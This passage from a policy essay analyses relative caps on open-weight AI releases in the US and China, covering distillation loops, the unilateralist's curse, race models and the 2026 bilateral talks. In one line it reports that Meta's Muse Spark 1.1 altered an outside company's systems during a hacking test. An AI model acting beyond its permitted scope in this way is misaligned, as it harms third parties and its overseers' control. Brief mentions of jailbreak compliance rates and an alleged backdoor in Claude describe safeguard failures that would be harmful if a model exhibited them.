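With an American margin of 5, the level rises by 5 points each time both countries have moved. In general it rises by m₁ + m₂ per round, if that sum is positive. If China set a margin of −2, the level would rise by 3 points a round, and with −5 it would stop after the first American release. China could also stop the rise without changing its law if its developers didn't match the first American model at 105. American developers could then go no higher, because American releases don't count towards the American limit.

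Testing errors can have the same effect as margins. In the earlier example, a strict regulator required a candidate to score 7 points below the reference, and a lenient one let it score 7 points above. If both regulators were lenient, the level could rise by up to 14 points a round, even though both laws were written to require parity.

Using the highest published score as the reference also pushes the limit up. If five models are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average. A regulator can avoid this by retesting the top model and using only the new result.

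### Following a rival that has no cap

In the table's third case, China has no cap and its open models improve by 6 points a round. Epoch AI's spring estimate, in which 8 points corresponded to four months, implies roughly the same pace. American developers match each Chinese release one round later, so they end each round 6 points behind.

The gap equals the rival's pace multiplied by the delay. At 2 points a month, a three-month delay creates a gap of 6 points and a one-month delay creates a gap of 2. If the pace of Chinese progress doubled, the gap from a three-month delay would grow to 12 points even though American regulators were no slower.

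The delay comes partly from the regulator's tests and partly from the time companies need to prepare a release. Meta said on August 10, 2026, that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and released Muse Spark Open 66 days later. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks Muse Spark Open was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by about a point.

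### The distillation loop

Now suppose that Chinese developers improve mainly by distilling American closed models, that is, by training on their outputs. If F(t) is the level of the best American closed model at time t, Chinese open models reach that level after a delay D, and American open models may follow after a further delay L:

Chinese open level = F(t − D)

American open level = F(t − D − L)

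The American ceiling then equals the level American closed models had reached some months earlier. In the table, D is six months and L is three, so American open models trail American closed ones by nine months, or 18 points. If D were the four to seven months that the UK AI Security Institute estimated for hacking, the total delay would be seven to ten months.

The last two rows of the table are identical, so release records alone can't show whether China depends on American models. The difference would appear if American closed models stopped improving. Chinese developers relying on distillation would catch up within six months and then stop improving, and the American ceiling would stop rising three months after that. Chinese laboratories also do their own research, so the real path is probably between the two cases.

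Because of this loop, if OpenAI and Anthropic guarded their outputs better and D rose from six months to nine, Chinese open models would fall back by 6 points, and so would the cap on American open developers. A company that withheld its best closed model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would also delay the cap's rise, because outsiders need to query a model to distil it.

Looser rules on distillation would have the opposite effect. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the practice in August on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", according to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*. Meta had distilled its own small open model, Muse Glimmer, from Muse Spark 1.2. But Meta is not entirely consistent. Lambert points out that the licence for Muse Spark Open also restricts how people may use the model's outputs, so it is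 unclear whether they may safely train other models on them.

A similar loop could arise without distillation. If Beijing refused licences to models in the world's top ten, better American closed models would raise the score needed for tenth place. Chinese developers, and then American ones, could then publish stronger models.

### Who gains when the ceiling rises

Under a relative cap, an American company can benefit from a competitor's success. Suppose it has finished an open model that scores 110 while the best Chinese one scores 100. It can't release the model until a Chinese company releases one that scores 110. A strong Chinese release would normally hurt the American company, but here it would also let the company start winning users and recovering its costs.

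Companies that sell only closed models would want the cap to stay low. A strong Chinese release would immediately give them one new competitor and, by raising the cap, might soon give them several American ones. Guarding their outputs against distillation would therefore protect them both by slowing Chinese developers and by keeping the cap on American developers low.

These interests would affect what companies told the government. Open developers would have reason to argue that Chinese models were excellent and that chip controls should be loose, and closed developers would have reason to argue the opposite. Both already have other motives for some of these positions, so officials would struggle to tell when the cap was influencing the advice.

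The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* instead proposes that laboratories publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in exchange for protection from antitrust law. That protection would let them cooperate against theft and distillation. The paper says the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, and that developers can't plan around occasional American releases.

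A schedule would let American developers release models without waiting for Chinese developers. But the proposal requires releases strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, and a cap without a margin would let American models only match them. The two policies could coexist only if the cap let American models exceed Chinese ones by some margin or exempted models that passed the evaluation.

### One publisher can raise the level for everyone

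Neither national cap binds a developer in a third country. If a French company published a model at 108 while the American and Chinese caps were frozen at 100, both countries would have to decide whether to count it. Counting it would raise both caps to 108, where they would freeze again. Ignoring it would stop American and Chinese developers from publishing models no more capable than one anyone could already download.

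No third country seemed close to doing this in October 2026. Mistral, the leading French developer, had announced a strong new model but had not yet published the weights. But a country can also build on another country's model. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Japan's largest model, Rakuten AI 3.0, was built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion on Alibaba's Qwen. Publishing such a model could also raise the limits if it surpassed the Chinese original.

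Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why the most willing actor matters so much. In their model, N actors each decide whether to do something that any one of them could do alone. All of them want the common good, but each makes an independent error in judging whether the action would help. If the action is in fact harmful and each actor has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

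P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. No developer has to be reckless or selfish for this to happen. The group's decision depends on its most optimistic member, and a larger group is likely to have a more optimistic one. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought rabbits to Australia in 1859, when many others could have done so but hadn't.

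National caps reduce the number of developers who can go first. Suppose five of the ten are Chinese, four are American and one is French, roughly the split among leading open developers in late 2026.

| Caps in force, without margins | Developers who could go first | Chance that someone publishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 40% |
| United States only | 6 | 26% |
| United States and China | 1 | 5% |

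The second cap achieves more than the first here, mainly because more of the developers are Chinese. The real chances would differ from those given by the formula. Developers read the same safety research and run similar tests, so their errors are not independent, which makes a release by someone less likely. But they also earn money and attention by publishing, which should make each of them more willing to release than an actor who cared only about the common good.

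Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each actor be more cautious when others could act too. If the true benefit and the errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1, an actor in a pair should go ahead only when it estimates the benefit at 0.54 or more, and an actor in a group of four only at 1 or more. A developer should take it as a warning if several others could have published a similar model but chose not to.

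A relative cap does not reflect developers' decisions to withhold a capability. If nine developers tested a capability and held it back, and a tenth published it, the cap would rise just as it would if all ten had judged it safe. A regulator could at least ask why the other nine had withheld it before letting American companies follow.

The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a useful action, because the most pessimistic party then decides. If a release were beneficial but the United States and China each had a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, giving each a veto would block it 29% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, adds that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support more conformity. That is a fair warning against applying the principle to every new idea, but it has less force for weights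 with dangerous abilities, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

### What formal models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

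Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ / (en),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. Using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 2 gives these chances of disaster:

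| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The effect of enmity probably applies to states too, since a government that fears a rival's lead has more reason to approve a risky release. The mechanism that Armstrong and colleagues call a ratchet, in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others, probably also applies. Two caps with positive margins work similarly, because each country takes a step that looks small compared with the other's last step.

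The finding that information makes the race more dangerous is harder to apply to relative caps. The danger arises because a leader that knows a rival is close cuts corners to stay ahead. A relative cap requires regulators to measure published models, but anyone can already test those, so publishing the scores reveals little. Sharing test results for unreleased models would reveal more, and a country that learned its rival was just behind might hurry.

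The biggest difference is that Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race in which only the winner's precautions matter, whereas open releases continue without a final winner. A country that is behind can still publish something dangerous, and each country can change course after seeing what the other has done.

Mladenovic and colleagues, whose two-player result appeared in the discussion of the game of chicken, also analyse races between many companies or countries. In such a race, a player publishes if it gains more from outsiders' help than the best competitor gains from the release.

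A made-up example shows why the order matters. Three developers score 100, 90 and 80, and each would gain 4 points by publishing. If the last developer publishes, it rises to 84 and the leader, which learns little, rises to 101, so the gap between them narrows by 3 points. If the leader publishes, it rises to 104, but the second developer learns a lot and rises to 98. The leader keeps its model closed because publishing would cut its advantage from 10 points to 6.

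This should hold for states as long as they care about their relative position, and it suggests that a country's policy will change with its rank. If Chinese developers took the lead, they would have more to lose by publishing, and the level of Chinese releases that sets the American cap might stop rising when it mattered most.

Mladenovic and colleagues also show that if players can be partly open, for example by publishing weights but not training data, a stable combination of choices always exists. If players must be fully open or fully closed, it is computationally hard in general to decide whether any stable outcome exists other than everyone staying closed. This difficulty concerns races with many players, but two governments could check every combination by hand. A more serious limitation for states is that every player in the model knows exactly what everyone would gain from each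 release. Mladenovic and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty and public commitments to it, both of which are central to a cap.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study a rule that pushes the other way. A regulator wants models to be more open, so it sets an openness threshold θ between 0 and 1 and charges a penalty p to a developer that falls short of it. The developer shares revenue with a specialist company that adapts the model for its own field. The developer keeps the model closed if

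p < θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁.

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, ε the reputation it gains from being open, c the cost of running the model, and α₀ and α₁ the model's performance before and after the specialist improves it. Suppose θ and δ are 0.5, ε is 0.15, c is 0.01 and the specialist improves the model very little. A penalty of about 0.67 is then enough to open a model with a performance of 1, but a model with a performance of 5 needs a penalty of about 3.35.

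A developer gives up more revenue by opening a stronger model. Qiu and colleagues find that for weak models, a well-chosen rule can leave both the developer and the specialist better off. For strong models, even a well-chosen rule can at most shift money from the developer to the specialist, and a badly chosen one leads the developer to keep its model closed and pay the penalty.

A government that wanted its companies to match foreign releases would face the same difficulty. A safe harbour might persuade a company to publish a mediocre model, but not its most profitable one. Qiu and colleagues leave out safety risks and competition between developers, so the rest of their analysis has little bearing on rival states.

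### Whether the two countries reacted to each other in 2026

American companies responded to Chinese ones. Meta had turned away from open models after the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025, but on August 10, 2026, less than four weeks after Kimi K3 launched, it released Muse Glimmer and promised a larger model. In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg presented open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot (Fortune, 2026). In October, the start-up Reflection introduced Beam, which it said was competitive with GLM-5.2 (CNA, *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*).

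Chinese companies responded, but with lower prices. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax cut prices after Nvidia and Reflection released open models that week. Rivals selling to the same customers would cut prices regardless of their governments' policies.

The timing of Meta's large release also has a commercial explanation. Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15, three days after unveiling two stronger closed models, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). OpenAI did something similar in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss two days before GPT-5. These were OpenAI's first open language models since ChatGPT appeared (Albergotti, 2025, *OpenAI launches new open models, rivaling offerings by DeepSeek and Meta*), and they came about half a year after DeepSeek's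 R1. Chinese competition may explain why both companies returned to open models, but the launch of a better product to sell explains the timing.

Dates can mislead in other ways. China published its draft export controls the day after Muse Spark Open came out, but officials had been working on them for months. Releases are also so frequent that one will often follow another by chance. Homeland Security News Wire names five Chinese laboratories that publish capable models every few months. If each publishes at random, on average once every four months, there is a 71% chance that at least one will do so in the month after any given American release.

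If each country held back because the other did, a pause in one should lead to a pause in the other. In mid-October, Lambert asked why Moonshot had been quiet since releasing Kimi K3 in July, and Zhipu since releasing GLM-5.3 in August. But American developers were publishing more than before. Lambert estimated that Muse Spark Open and Beam had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

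The pattern most resembles the table's third case, in which American developers follow an uncapped China, except that the United States had no cap either. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, which was about four months old, but below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. By his ranking, a moving cap would have allowed the release, while a cap frozen in July at GLM-5.2's level would have blocked it.

There is less evidence that either government set its release policy in response to the other's. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3 intensified the debate in Washington, and that in July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. But the White House then left open models out of its testing framework. Its list of 15 critical technologies also omitted them, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan,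 2026).

Beijing could track these decisions even though the White House kept its framework private. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported the exemption to Chinese readers the next day. The clearest Chinese reaction to American AI came over the summer, when officials raised concerns about Mythos with companies. Mythos was a closed model, so the officials were responding to what an American company could do rather than to what it had published.

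Commercial pressure may also explain the quiet autumn in China. The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* cites reports that DeepSeek was about to raise at least $12 billion before a share listing in 2027, and that Moonshot planned to list early that year. A commentary in Caixin Global argues that impatient investors will push Chinese developers to stop subsidising competitors with free weights. Moonshot already requires cloud companies that host Kimi K3 to sign a commercial agreement.

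Companies with other products to sell face less of this pressure. Amazon unveiled its first open-weight model in December, and an analyst quoted in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* says open models can bring work to a company's cloud services and hardware. American publishers might therefore keep going while Chinese start-ups slowed down. A cap tied to Chinese releases would then stop rising because of decisions by Chinese investors, and the American publishers would soon reach it.

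## How two national caps could become an agreement

A relative cap lets one country respond to another's releases without an agreement. If the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of that response can lead both to limit their releases, as long as each expects to face a similar choice again.

### Restraint through later punishment

Suppose each round brings a new dangerous capability, and the payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma: 2 for releasing alone, 0 each for joint restraint and −3 each for joint release. Both governments hold back until one releases, and then both release in every later round. Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. The round after that has weight δ², and so on.

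always hold = 0

release now = 2 − 3(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 2 − 3δ / (1 − δ)

Releasing does not pay if

δ ≥ (2 − 0) / (2 − (−3)) = 2/5.

The numerator is what a government gains by releasing once while its rival holds back. The denominator is the difference between its payoff in that round and its payoff in each punished round that follows. The fraction equals 40%, so a government should hold back if it cares about the next round at least 40% as much as about this one.

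Less favourable assumptions raise the weight that restraint requires:

| Assumption | Weight needed |
| --- | --- |
| The rival notices at once and punishes forever | 0.40 |
| The rival notices one round late | 0.63 |
| The rival punishes for one round, then both hold again | 0.67 |
| After each round, there is a 50% chance that no further round follows | 0.80 |

The last row could describe a change of leader. Trump has two years left in office, and a successor might drop the arrangement.

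Open weights fit this model badly because nobody can undo a release, whereas two shops can return to their old prices after a price war. If one country publishes a model at 110 points, its rival can only respond by releasing a more capable one, say at 120. That release is just as permanent, and it harms the rival itself and every other country along with the offender. If a model at 120 could help someone start a pandemic, releasing it would do far more harm than the release it was meant to punish.

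The threat also fails if both governments know that 120 is the last level that matters. Both will release at 120 because there is no later round in which the other could retaliate. Since both expect this whatever happens at 110, the threat to release at 120 can't deter either from releasing at 110.

A government could punish a release through trade instead, by withholding chips or market access, and lift the penalty later. In the example, the offender would have to lose at least 2 from the penalty. Raising the permitted level in small steps would help too, because each violation would do less permanent harm and the next chance to respond would come sooner.

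### What each side could check

Breaking a promise not to publish is hard to hide. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that this makes open weights unusually well suited to cooperation between rivals. Researchers anywhere can download a published model and test whether it meets an agreed standard without trusting its developer.

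A check after release is enough if the agreement covers how developers should document or test their models, because a developer that falls short can do better next time. But if the agreement covers which capabilities the public should never get, the check has to happen before release.

Leaks are harder to judge. A file may appear online without a developer's name, and a government could pass off a deliberate release as a theft. A secret transfer may leave outsiders with nothing to download. An agreement on publication could reasonably ignore a transfer to a country's own army, which doesn't give the model to criminals. But it would then do nothing about models built in secret for military use. In the July piece that Anthropic published, the company's Dario Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its military and security services.

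### Notice, shared tests and a fixed delay

Advance notice would move part of the check ahead of the release and reduce the reward for going first. In the earlier example, a country gained by going first only if its rival took more than 60% of the model's useful life to match it. Suppose the model is useful for ten months and the rival needs seven months to respond. The first country gains 0.5. If it has to announce the release two months ahead and the rival starts work at once, the first country is alone for only five months and loses 0.5.

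If the two countries are in a game of chicken, advance notice of a release could backfire, because the government that receives it might hurry to publish first. The agreement would have to bar both sides from publishing during the notice period.

Each government would also need to know its own companies' plans. China's proposed licence would give the Commerce Ministry that information, even if approval were automatic. The American government has no equivalent, because its voluntary August framework excludes open models. It would have to start reviewing open models, or at least require companies to report planned releases, before it could promise notice.

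With shared testing, both governments would know how dangerous a model was before anyone could download it. Neither is likely to give unpublished weights to the other's testers, since that would transfer the technology. The testers could instead query the model on its developer's servers. However, the developer might fear that they would use the answers to train another model, and the model's refusals could hide some of its abilities. More simply, each government could run the same tests on its own companies' models and exchange the results, but each would then have to trust the results it received.

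A fixed delay would not require the two countries to agree on a score. Both could require developers to offer a model as a closed service for, say, 90 days before publishing its weights. Outsiders could check both dates, and defenders could use the time to repair their systems. Zhipu has used such a delay, and Meta gave 66 days' notice of its large open release though no rule required it. But a delay only slows the spread of dangerous capabilities. The weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen would still be published after 90 days unless the agreement also let someone stop the release.

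### A joint ceiling

Under a joint ceiling, both countries would forbid open releases above a level K, and K would rise only when both agreed. Two relative caps without margins also hold both countries at one level, but that level is wherever the last release left it. With a joint ceiling, negotiators could choose K based on what a model at that level could do. The limit would then be absolute, even if it began as a pair of relative caps.

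The ceiling on publication might be easier to accept in Washington than a slowdown in AI development, because American companies could keep improving the closed models in which they lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. The United States could accept the ceiling without settling that question.

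China would give up more than the United States. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face are built from Chinese originals. Trivium's Kendra Schaefer says publishing weights has become a geopolitical position for China. Beijing would probably want something in return for limiting releases, such as easier access to chips, and that would reopen the argument about the American lead.

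### Cooperation on standards

Most published proposals favour absolute thresholds, and most would start with something less ambitious than a joint ceiling. Loke and Casper suggest a working group of technical and policy experts from both countries, advised by the leading developers. If it went well, the group could produce shared standards for high-risk open models and eventually "red lines", which would be absolute limits on capability or risk that no model, open or closed, should exceed.

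The case for an agreement is that the American and Chinese governments both want open models to thrive, and a serious incident could turn the public in both countries against those models. Both governments have also begun to look for the dangers. China's internet regulator has urged open developers to assess security flaws more carefully, and a think tank linked to the government has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. In the United States, CAISI tests Chinese models.

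The main objection, which Loke and Casper raise themselves, is that either side could use safety standards against the other. Events in the summer of 2026 gave some reason for that fear. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, American officials considered extra security reviews for Chinese models, while China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba banned the model internally. The centre warns that such exchanges could undermine the talks. A working group could still be useful if it kept to tests that both sides can repeat.

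### Mandatory tests at home and abroad

Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. His threshold is an absolute level of capability, so it wouldn't depend on what rival countries have released. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt, and the tests would show whether open models are riskier. He thinks the tests have to be global to be effective, including in China, and that China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because an attack would threaten it too.

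The same piece calls for tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. China is unlikely to welcome those as part of a safety package. According to Trivium, Chinese commentators now describe a ban on distillation as an unfair trading practice. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* objects that Anthropic's approach would target Chinese developers while sparing Mistral, Google and others. That criticism fits the distillation proposal better than the tests, which would apply to models from any country, but Beijing would be judging the whole package.

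MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, would begin with American law. He wants the government's risk review to cover open models, Congress to make the review mandatory, and models that fail to be banned. This threshold is also absolute. His best example is Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which altered an outside company's systems during a hacking test because a contractor had set up the test wrongly. Meta disclosed this in August, shortly before it promised to publish a later version's weights. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt the later version from review merely because Meta would give it away.

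He also answers the common objection that users can strip an open model's safeguards. He replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is weak because a closed model's provider can watch for such attempts and cut off the account. A better answer would be to test the model with its safeguards already removed.

The second objection is that criminals would ignore a ban. MacCarthy points out that American law can reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, so a ban would make dangerous weights much harder for ordinary users to find. A state-backed hacking group could still keep its own copy. He accepts that foreign companies and data centres are the real gap in enforcement, and would close it by working with China, which already cooperates with the United States against child-abuse networks and online scam centres.

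MacCarthy would make safety compliance a condition of selling in the American market. He thinks this would give the US government leverage in the talks, but the leverage may be smaller than he hopes because Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models without paying the developers. Losing such users would reduce those developers' influence but have little effect on their direct income.

The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* disputes the need for such limits. It argues that a would-be bioterrorist also lacks laboratory skills, materials and equipment, and that closed models can supply much of the same text. It also says that foreign open models will stay available whatever American law requires. This last argument loses its force if China adopts the same tests, but the other two still apply. They suggest that governments should also control what an attacker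 has to buy, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Controls elsewhere in the supply chain

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the most familiar chokepoint, since few companies can make them. A chip control typically has an absolute threshold, such as a performance level. A rule against distillation controls how developers train a model and needs no capability threshold.

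These controls act before publication, while prevention is still possible, and they don't require China's consent. But by limiting the supply of chips, they slow progress on safe Chinese models as well as dangerous ones. They may also lose their effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as they tried to develop their own, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times expect further curbs to speed up that effort.

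Chip controls are most useful to an agreement as something to trade. The United States can relax them in return for China's promise of restraint and tighten them again if China breaks that promise.

### Scheduled American releases

The Manhattan Institute plan for scheduled releases combines the two kinds of threshold, because each model would have to beat the Chinese alternatives and pass an independent risk evaluation. Let k be the level of the best Chinese open model and A the highest level the evaluators would accept. Simplifying capability and danger to a single scale, an American release c would have to satisfy

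k < c ≤ A.

The relative part sets a minimum instead of a maximum, and the absolute part limits the danger. The institute says there is a range between the two, but it may be narrow. Each stronger Chinese release would shrink that range, and once the minimum, k, reached the absolute limit, A, no American model could meet both conditions. The laboratories would then have to miss their schedule, or the evaluators would have to accept more risk.

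The institute's reasons are mainly about competition and trust. It cites CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. Safer defaults would protect ordinary businesses, though not against someone who removes the safeguards.

A more serious problem with using the plan as a basis for an agreement with China is that it commits American companies to publishing better models than Chinese ones, which is the opposite of promising not to go first. If China made the same commitment, open models would keep getting more capable until they reached the evaluators' limits. Publishing older models on a schedule, below a joint ceiling, would avoid this, but it wouldn't meet the institute's goal of beating the Chinese alternatives.

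### Where the official talks stand

In May 2026, American and Chinese officials were considering AI talks that might cover misuse of powerful open-source tools by criminals and other non-state groups, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*. By September, the American side had other priorities. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Washington wanted to raise distillation and worried about a future Chinese model with the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Bessent would lead the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

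After Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 24, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. An open release might not count as an incident, even if it gave everyone a dangerous new capability.

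Chinese negotiators had more detailed plans for the November talks, according to a state media account summarised in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*. They wanted to define major risks and serious loss of control, and to set rules on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. A reporting deadline would be valuable after a leak. Schaefer doubts that it would hold in a crisis, because China's conduct during the Covid-19 pandemic suggests that Beijing would withhold information.

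Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the two leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in AI's military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

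Open weights appear to have no formal place on the agenda of the US-China dialogue as of early December 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the approach to open-source models among the questions the dialogue still has to settle. It also warns about who attends, citing a 2024 meeting in Geneva where the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

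Trump has given mixed signals. Lianhe Zaobao reports that five days after the September summit he said he did not want to govern AI with Xi, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. In Shenzhen he opposed "globalist regulation", although Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said both leaders wanted regulations. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who considers anything like an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

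An agreement to give notice and share testing methods is more realistic. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The two militaries already hold working groups on crisis communication and avoiding dangerous encounters, though a memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on December 14 and 15, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*.

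### Countries outside the agreement

An agreement between two countries would not bind the French company Mistral, which Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* names among the notable open-weight start-ups. If Mistral published a model above the agreed ceiling, K, the two governments could let K rise automatically. But the fixed ceiling would then depend partly on what others release, and companies held back by it would have a reason to help a foreign developer exceed it. Bringing France in from the start would be safer. Few countries can train a leading model, so the negotiation would still be fairly small.

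Many more countries use open models than publish leading ones. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model and will instead adapt open ones to their own languages and laws. If only the United States restricted its developers, these users could turn to China, which announced AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Under a joint ceiling at K, they would keep the open models they had, but for anything stronger than K they would depend on closed services that an American or Chinese company could withdraw.

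These countries would therefore bear some of the burden of a rule they had not negotiated, and they would have reason to back a developer not bound by it. They would also benefit from the rule, since a pathogen made with a published model could spread to them as easily as to anyone else. The Chinese plan for the November talks called for more countries to have a say. A commitment to publish capable models below the ceiling on a regular schedule would give these countries a practical reason to support the rule.
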